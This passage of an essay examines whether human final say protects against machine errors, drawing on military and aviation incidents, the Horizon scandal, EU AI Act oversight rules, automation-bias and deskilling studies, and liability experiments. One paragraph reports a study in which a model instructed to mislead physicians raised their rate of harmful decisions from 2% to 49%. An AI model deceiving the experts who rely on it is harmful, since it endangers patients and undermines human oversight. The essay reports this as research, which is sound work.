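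The law had not changed by March 2026, when the House of Lords debated an amendment to abolish the presumption that computer evidence is reliable. The amendment, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have let courts admit computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Keen, speaking for the Conservatives, said the need to remove the presumption was clear and asked what had become of the consultation, which had closed almost a year earlier.

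Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, had left a meeting with the minister believing she would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. He also quoted a letter from her saying that France, Germany and India all require some proof that digital evidence is reliable, and said their criminal courts still functioned. Baroness Chakrabarti, who had proposed the amendment, withdrew it. This left in place the presumption, which one speaker called an "absurdity", according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate.

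### What the four cases have in common

| | Time to decide | Access to the underlying data | Route of appeal | Prior rule for conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado | About a minute | A symbol and one failed identity check | Headquarters, through a radio relay | Crew could fire in self-defence once the criteria were met |
| *Vincennes* | About seven minutes | Good, but changes in altitude were hard to read | Other ships, by radio | Captain judged whether the aircraft was a threat |
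| Überlingen | 36 seconds after the TCAS instruction | A traffic display and two opposite instructions | The controller, whom the crew didn't tell | Incomplete and contradictory |
| Horizon | Months or years | Branch records only | Helpline and courts | Courts presumed that the computer worked |

Time pressure can't explain all four cases. The sub-postmasters had far more time than anyone else, but it didn't help most of them because they could not examine Horizon. Access to data is also not enough, since the crew of the *Vincennes* had accurate figures on board. They needed the figures in a form they could take in during a battle, or a colleague who had read them separately and was willing to speak up.

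An appeal helps only if the person who hears it has different information. The Patriot crew's headquarters had different information, but the crew could barely contact it. In the Horizon cases, the courts were accessible but usually had the same Horizon figures as the Post Office and no independent way to check them.

Aviation's rule on TCAS and the courts' presumption that Horizon worked both favour the machine, but the first is sensible and the second helped to convict innocent people. A crew with 36 seconds to act cannot investigate, so it needs to know in advance which instruction to follow, and regulators can study the system's mistakes and correct the system afterwards. The courts had time to investigate whether Horizon worked, which is the purpose of a criminal trial, but they presumed that it did. An organisation setting a rule for disagreements should therefore consider how much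 checking is possible before the decision is due, as well as which side is usually right.

These cases were recorded because people died or went to prison, so they don't show how often such arrangements fail. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Looking only at the successes would make automatic firing seem like an obvious choice. Collisions that TCAS prevented get much less attention than the one at Überlingen.

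The inquiries also can't establish how much each factor mattered. The RAF listed eight groups of contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, including poor training. But if nine in ten of the crews who fired correctly had the same training, training alone would not distinguish them from the crew who fired wrongly. To measure the effect of each factor, investigators would need to study uneventful engagements as closely as disastrous ones. The *Sides* offers a rare comparison, because its crew watched the same aircraft as the *Vincennes* at the same moment and judged it correctly, although they were not in the middle of a gun battle.

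Knowing the outcome can also distort judgements about blame. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley called this hindsight bias, since the officer had done what the Army trained officers to do. Central Command decided not to punish the officer.

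## Does giving a person the final word protect against machine errors?

People had the final word when a missile crew fired on the Tornado and when courts convicted the sub-postmasters, but in both cases they relied on a machine's mistaken output. Lawmakers have nevertheless made human oversight one of their main safeguards against such mistakes. Oversight can work only if the person can spot an error and is willing to overrule the machine.

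### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, lending, welfare, policing and courts. Companies that build such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

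- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a suspect's face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each of them would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches. If their errors are independent, 9% of false matches get past both, but if they tend to be wrong about the same faces, up to 30% do. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

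No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, mainly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

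Warning people about automation bias may not achieve much. A warning may change how readily a benefits officer accepts risk scores overall, but it doesn't show which scores are wrong. The company that builds the system also has little control over the officer's workload or what happens to officers who overrule the system. Article 26 of the EU AI Act partly addresses this by requiring the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

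Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that a contract requires and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

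A lender that has an employee approve each of the machine's refusals can argue that no decision was "solely" automated. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited this argument by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

### Green's objection

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and finds that the evidence suggests people cannot do the required oversight. As a result, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them.

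Green argues that rules requiring human oversight create a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability. Suppose a welfare agency buys software that scores claimants for fraud risk and is often wrong about people with irregular incomes. When critics object, the agency can reply that a caseworker makes every decision. But the caseworker sees only the score and can't tell when it is wrong. If a claimant wrongly loses their benefits, the blame falls on the caseworker who approved the decision rather than on the agency or the vendor.

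Green also criticises policies that offer human review only after the machine has decided. Such a review usually depends on the affected person suspecting a mistake and being able to argue that there was one. The sub-postmasters could not make that argument without Fujitsu's records.

Under Green's alternative, *institutional oversight*, an agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that people can carry out any oversight it proposes. The public must then have a chance to review and approve the justification before the agency adopts the algorithm. This shifts the burden from the official who has to catch the algorithm's mistakes to the agency that wants to use it.

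The demand for evidence is the strongest part of Green's proposal, because an agency can test its caseworkers before relying on them. Public approval is a weaker safeguard, since the agency would supply most of the evidence. Approval in advance also can't catch a fault that appears only in use, such as the one in Allegheny County that hotline workers partly made up for by checking families' records. Even with institutional oversight, agencies therefore still need people who can question individual results, and Green's proposal allows this if the agency can show that they do it well.

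### Can experts catch the errors?

An obvious reply to Green is to give an expert the final word. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each one looked. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

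| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Based on their accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, they would rate about 71% of the last 40 mammograms correctly. The supposed AI was right on 70% of those, so giving these radiologists the final word would barely improve overall accuracy. Inexperienced radiologists would rate about 62% correctly, which is worse than accepting every suggestion.

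*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. It cautions that the figures can't be applied directly to practice, because the researchers simulated the AI and made 12 of its last 40 suggestions wrong. The comparison also doesn't show how the same radiologists would have rated the 12 films without a suggestion. If those films were unusually hard, the radiologists would have made some of the errors without the AI.

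AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later study that recorded where radiologists looked. When the AI wrongly gave the all-clear, the share of cancers that the typical radiologist detected fell from 71% to 39%. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so although they had the authority to overrule the AI, they had examined the evidence for doing so less closely.

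Experts may resist false alarms better than false all-clears. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI. A false alarm gives the expert a particular spot to check, which a false all-clear does not. But with nine readers and 20 scans, the study is too small to be conclusive.

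None of these machines had been instructed to mislead people. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 225 physicians in which a model instructed to mislead them raised the rate of harmful decisions from 2% to 49%. Clinical experience gave no clear protection.

### Does the skill last?

An expert's final word also protects less against machine errors if working with the machine erodes their expertise, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss of skill in doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Their main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can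 become cancer.

Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, then used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience, so they had already learned to work without AI.

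The fall of 6 percentage points could have been anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5, allowing for chance. The study was also observational, and critics have offered several other explanations for it:

- *Workload.* Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre, in its *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors may find less. The real increase was probably larger, because the researchers left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the AI arrived.
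- *Different patients.* The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remained.
- *Time spent looking.* Zhou also notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths.

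Osmani doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might just have changed their habits. That would be no better for patients examined without AI, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

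| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the Norwegian trial, neither experienced nor inexperienced doctors were significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. The Polish study's estimated odds ratio was 0.69, where 1 means no change and a lower number means fewer detections. The Norwegian range was 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced doctors and 0.79 to 1.34 for inexperienced ones, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely there, although a smaller loss would fit both studies. The Norwegian trial had no comparison group that never used AI, and it used a different product and a different measure from the Polish study. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

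Replying to letters about their study, Budzyń and two colleagues asked for better trials and called the study hypothesis-generating, which is a fair description of the evidence. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may reasonably shift their attention to other parts of the job when a machine takes over one part. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the remaining human skills lapse, and they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. A hospital could start keeping those records now to find out whether its own doctors are losing skill.

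### Who gets the blame?

Someone who correctly doubts the machine may still agree with it. Allan Tucker of Brunel University told the Science Media Centre that experts might see agreement as less risky because, if they overruled an AI and turned out to be wrong, they would have to defend that decision.

Research on mock juries gives them some reason to think so. In November 2026 Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported that jurors side with the patient more often when a radiologist has disagreed with an AI. The figures come from an experiment that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), it had more than 1,300 participants. They read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain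 bleed or a lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by a company that sells radiology AI, gives the full comparison:

| | Held liable for missed brain bleed | Held liable for missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The jurors had reason to fault the radiologist, because a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning misses a chance to help the patient. But they judged only a case in which the warning was correct. In the earlier example of chest X-rays, a machine raised about 24 false alarms for every cancer it found. A radiologist who dismissed all 25 flags would be right 24 times, but a jury would hear only about the missed cancer. When Bernstein and colleagues told jurors in the brain-bleed case that half of the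 AI's flags were false, the share who held the radiologist liable fell from 72.9% to 48.8%.

Suppose a radiologist thinks an AI's flag has a 4% chance of being right. If they follow it, the patient has another scan, and the radiologist faces almost no consequences if the flag was false. If they dismiss it, there is a 4% chance that they have missed a cancer despite a recorded warning from the AI. Following the flag is safer for the radiologist, even if the scan isn't worth its cost and risk to the patient. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he is concerned about this kind of "defensive medicine".

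Liability may also push people to agree with an AI that finds nothing. Jurors were more lenient if the AI had missed the problem too, so a mistaken all-clear gives the radiologist some protection from blame and less reason to search the film again. But all the imaginary patients had a bleed or cancer, so the experiment doesn't show how jurors would treat a doctor who overruled an all-clear and ordered a needless test.

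Penn State Health's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a follow-up that Bernstein's team published in Nature Health in March 2026. The radiologist again missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged the bleed, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it twice. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, which appears to be an earlier version of the same study, had 282 participants.

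The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the second reading reduced the blame without helping the patient. A clinic might introduce second readings to protect its doctors, but would need other evidence that they make diagnoses more accurate. They would also take some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

These experiments measured what jurors think and did not test whether real radiologists agree with AI more often as a result. Real jurors also hear witnesses and discuss the case, and Bettelheim reports few legal precedents. However, the results fit Green's concern about blame. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than the AI's vendor, the hospital or regulators, because the physician seemed to be in control. This resembles the double bind that Woods saw in users of expert systems.

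In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Laws that protected doctors who followed the AI would give them another reason to agree with it, unless the laws also protected reasonable, documented disagreement.

### The best case for the final word

None of this shows that the machine should decide alone, because the best argument for keeping a person in charge doesn't depend on that person being more accurate on average.

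Part of the argument for giving a person the final word is accountability. An official who signs a decision can be questioned about it and can lose their job for making it carelessly. This gives them a reason to take care, and gives the affected person someone to hold to account. The argument holds only if the official could have decided differently. Otherwise, the official becomes the scapegoat that Green describes.

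Legitimacy is a separate reason to give a person the final word. A defendant facing detention may reasonably want a hearing from someone who can listen, understand an unusual circumstance and change their mind. A fair hearing has value even if it doesn't improve the average decision, so experiments on accuracy can't refute this reason. They can show whether overrides harm other people, as in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, where judges' overrides increased misconduct. An official who approves whatever the machine recommends provides no real hearing, so employing that official adds little legitimacy.

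The person may also know something the machine doesn't, as the hotline workers and some of the loan evaluators did. Green recognises the case for human discretion, since no fixed set of rules can anticipate everyone's circumstances.

The final reason is protection against rare, severe failures, which average accuracy hides. Suppose a benefits system decides 10,000 claims and gets 200 wrong. In 195 of those, it miscalculates a payment slightly. In the other five, it records a living claimant as dead and stops all their payments, which does 100 times as much harm. A reviewer corrects those five but also introduces small errors into 50 correct decisions:

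| | Wrong decisions | Accuracy | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 200 | 98.0% | 695 |
| Machine and reviewer | 245 | 97.6% | 245 |

The reviewer makes the system less accurate but cuts the harm by almost two-thirds. Researchers who counted only correct decisions would recommend removing the reviewer.

This example assumes that the reviewer notices all five severe errors, but the research on complacency shows how hard it is to watch for a failure that almost never happens. The assumption is plausible when the error is obvious to anyone with ordinary knowledge, such as when the system lists a claimant as dead and the reviewer is on the phone with them. It is much less plausible when the failure looks like every other case. The Patriot crew saw the same symbol for a misclassified friendly aircraft as for a real missile.

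### What the person needs

Each of these arguments assumes that the person can reach a different conclusion from the machine and act on it. That takes four things:

- *Time.* A reviewer with 80 cases in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each. If the file takes 20 minutes to read, the reviewer can only check that the machine's answer looks reasonable. Green made this point about human reviewers of automated decisions on online platforms, who often have many cases and a tight schedule, as Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports.
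- *Independent information.* The reviewer needs evidence that the machine didn't use, or access to the evidence it did use, and preferably a chance to look at it before seeing the machine's answer.
- *Authority.* The reviewer must be able to change the decision, and to do so without much more effort than agreeing takes. If overruling the machine requires a written explanation and a supervisor's signature, but accepting its answer takes one click, a busy reviewer will accept some answers that they doubt.
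- *No penalty for justified dissent.* Employers and courts should judge an override by what the person knew at the time, including how often the machine raises false alarms. They should judge agreement the same way, because someone who accepts an obviously wrong answer has also made a mistake.

Article 14 is clearest about the power to override. It doesn't set a minimum time per case, require information from outside the system, or protect a reviewer who overrules the system. An organisation could therefore comply with its wording and still have reviewers who catch very few errors.

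The organisation can test whether its reviewers catch machine errors by planting some. It takes past cases with known answers, replaces a few of the machine's outputs with wrong ones and mixes these cases into the reviewers' ordinary work, ensuring that nobody acts on the results. Planted errors should be rare, because reviewers who see as many as the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study did may become unusually suspicious. If 50 reviewers each handle 200 cases and one case in 100 contains a planted error, the organisation gets 100 tests. It should also count how often reviewers overrule correct outputs, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.
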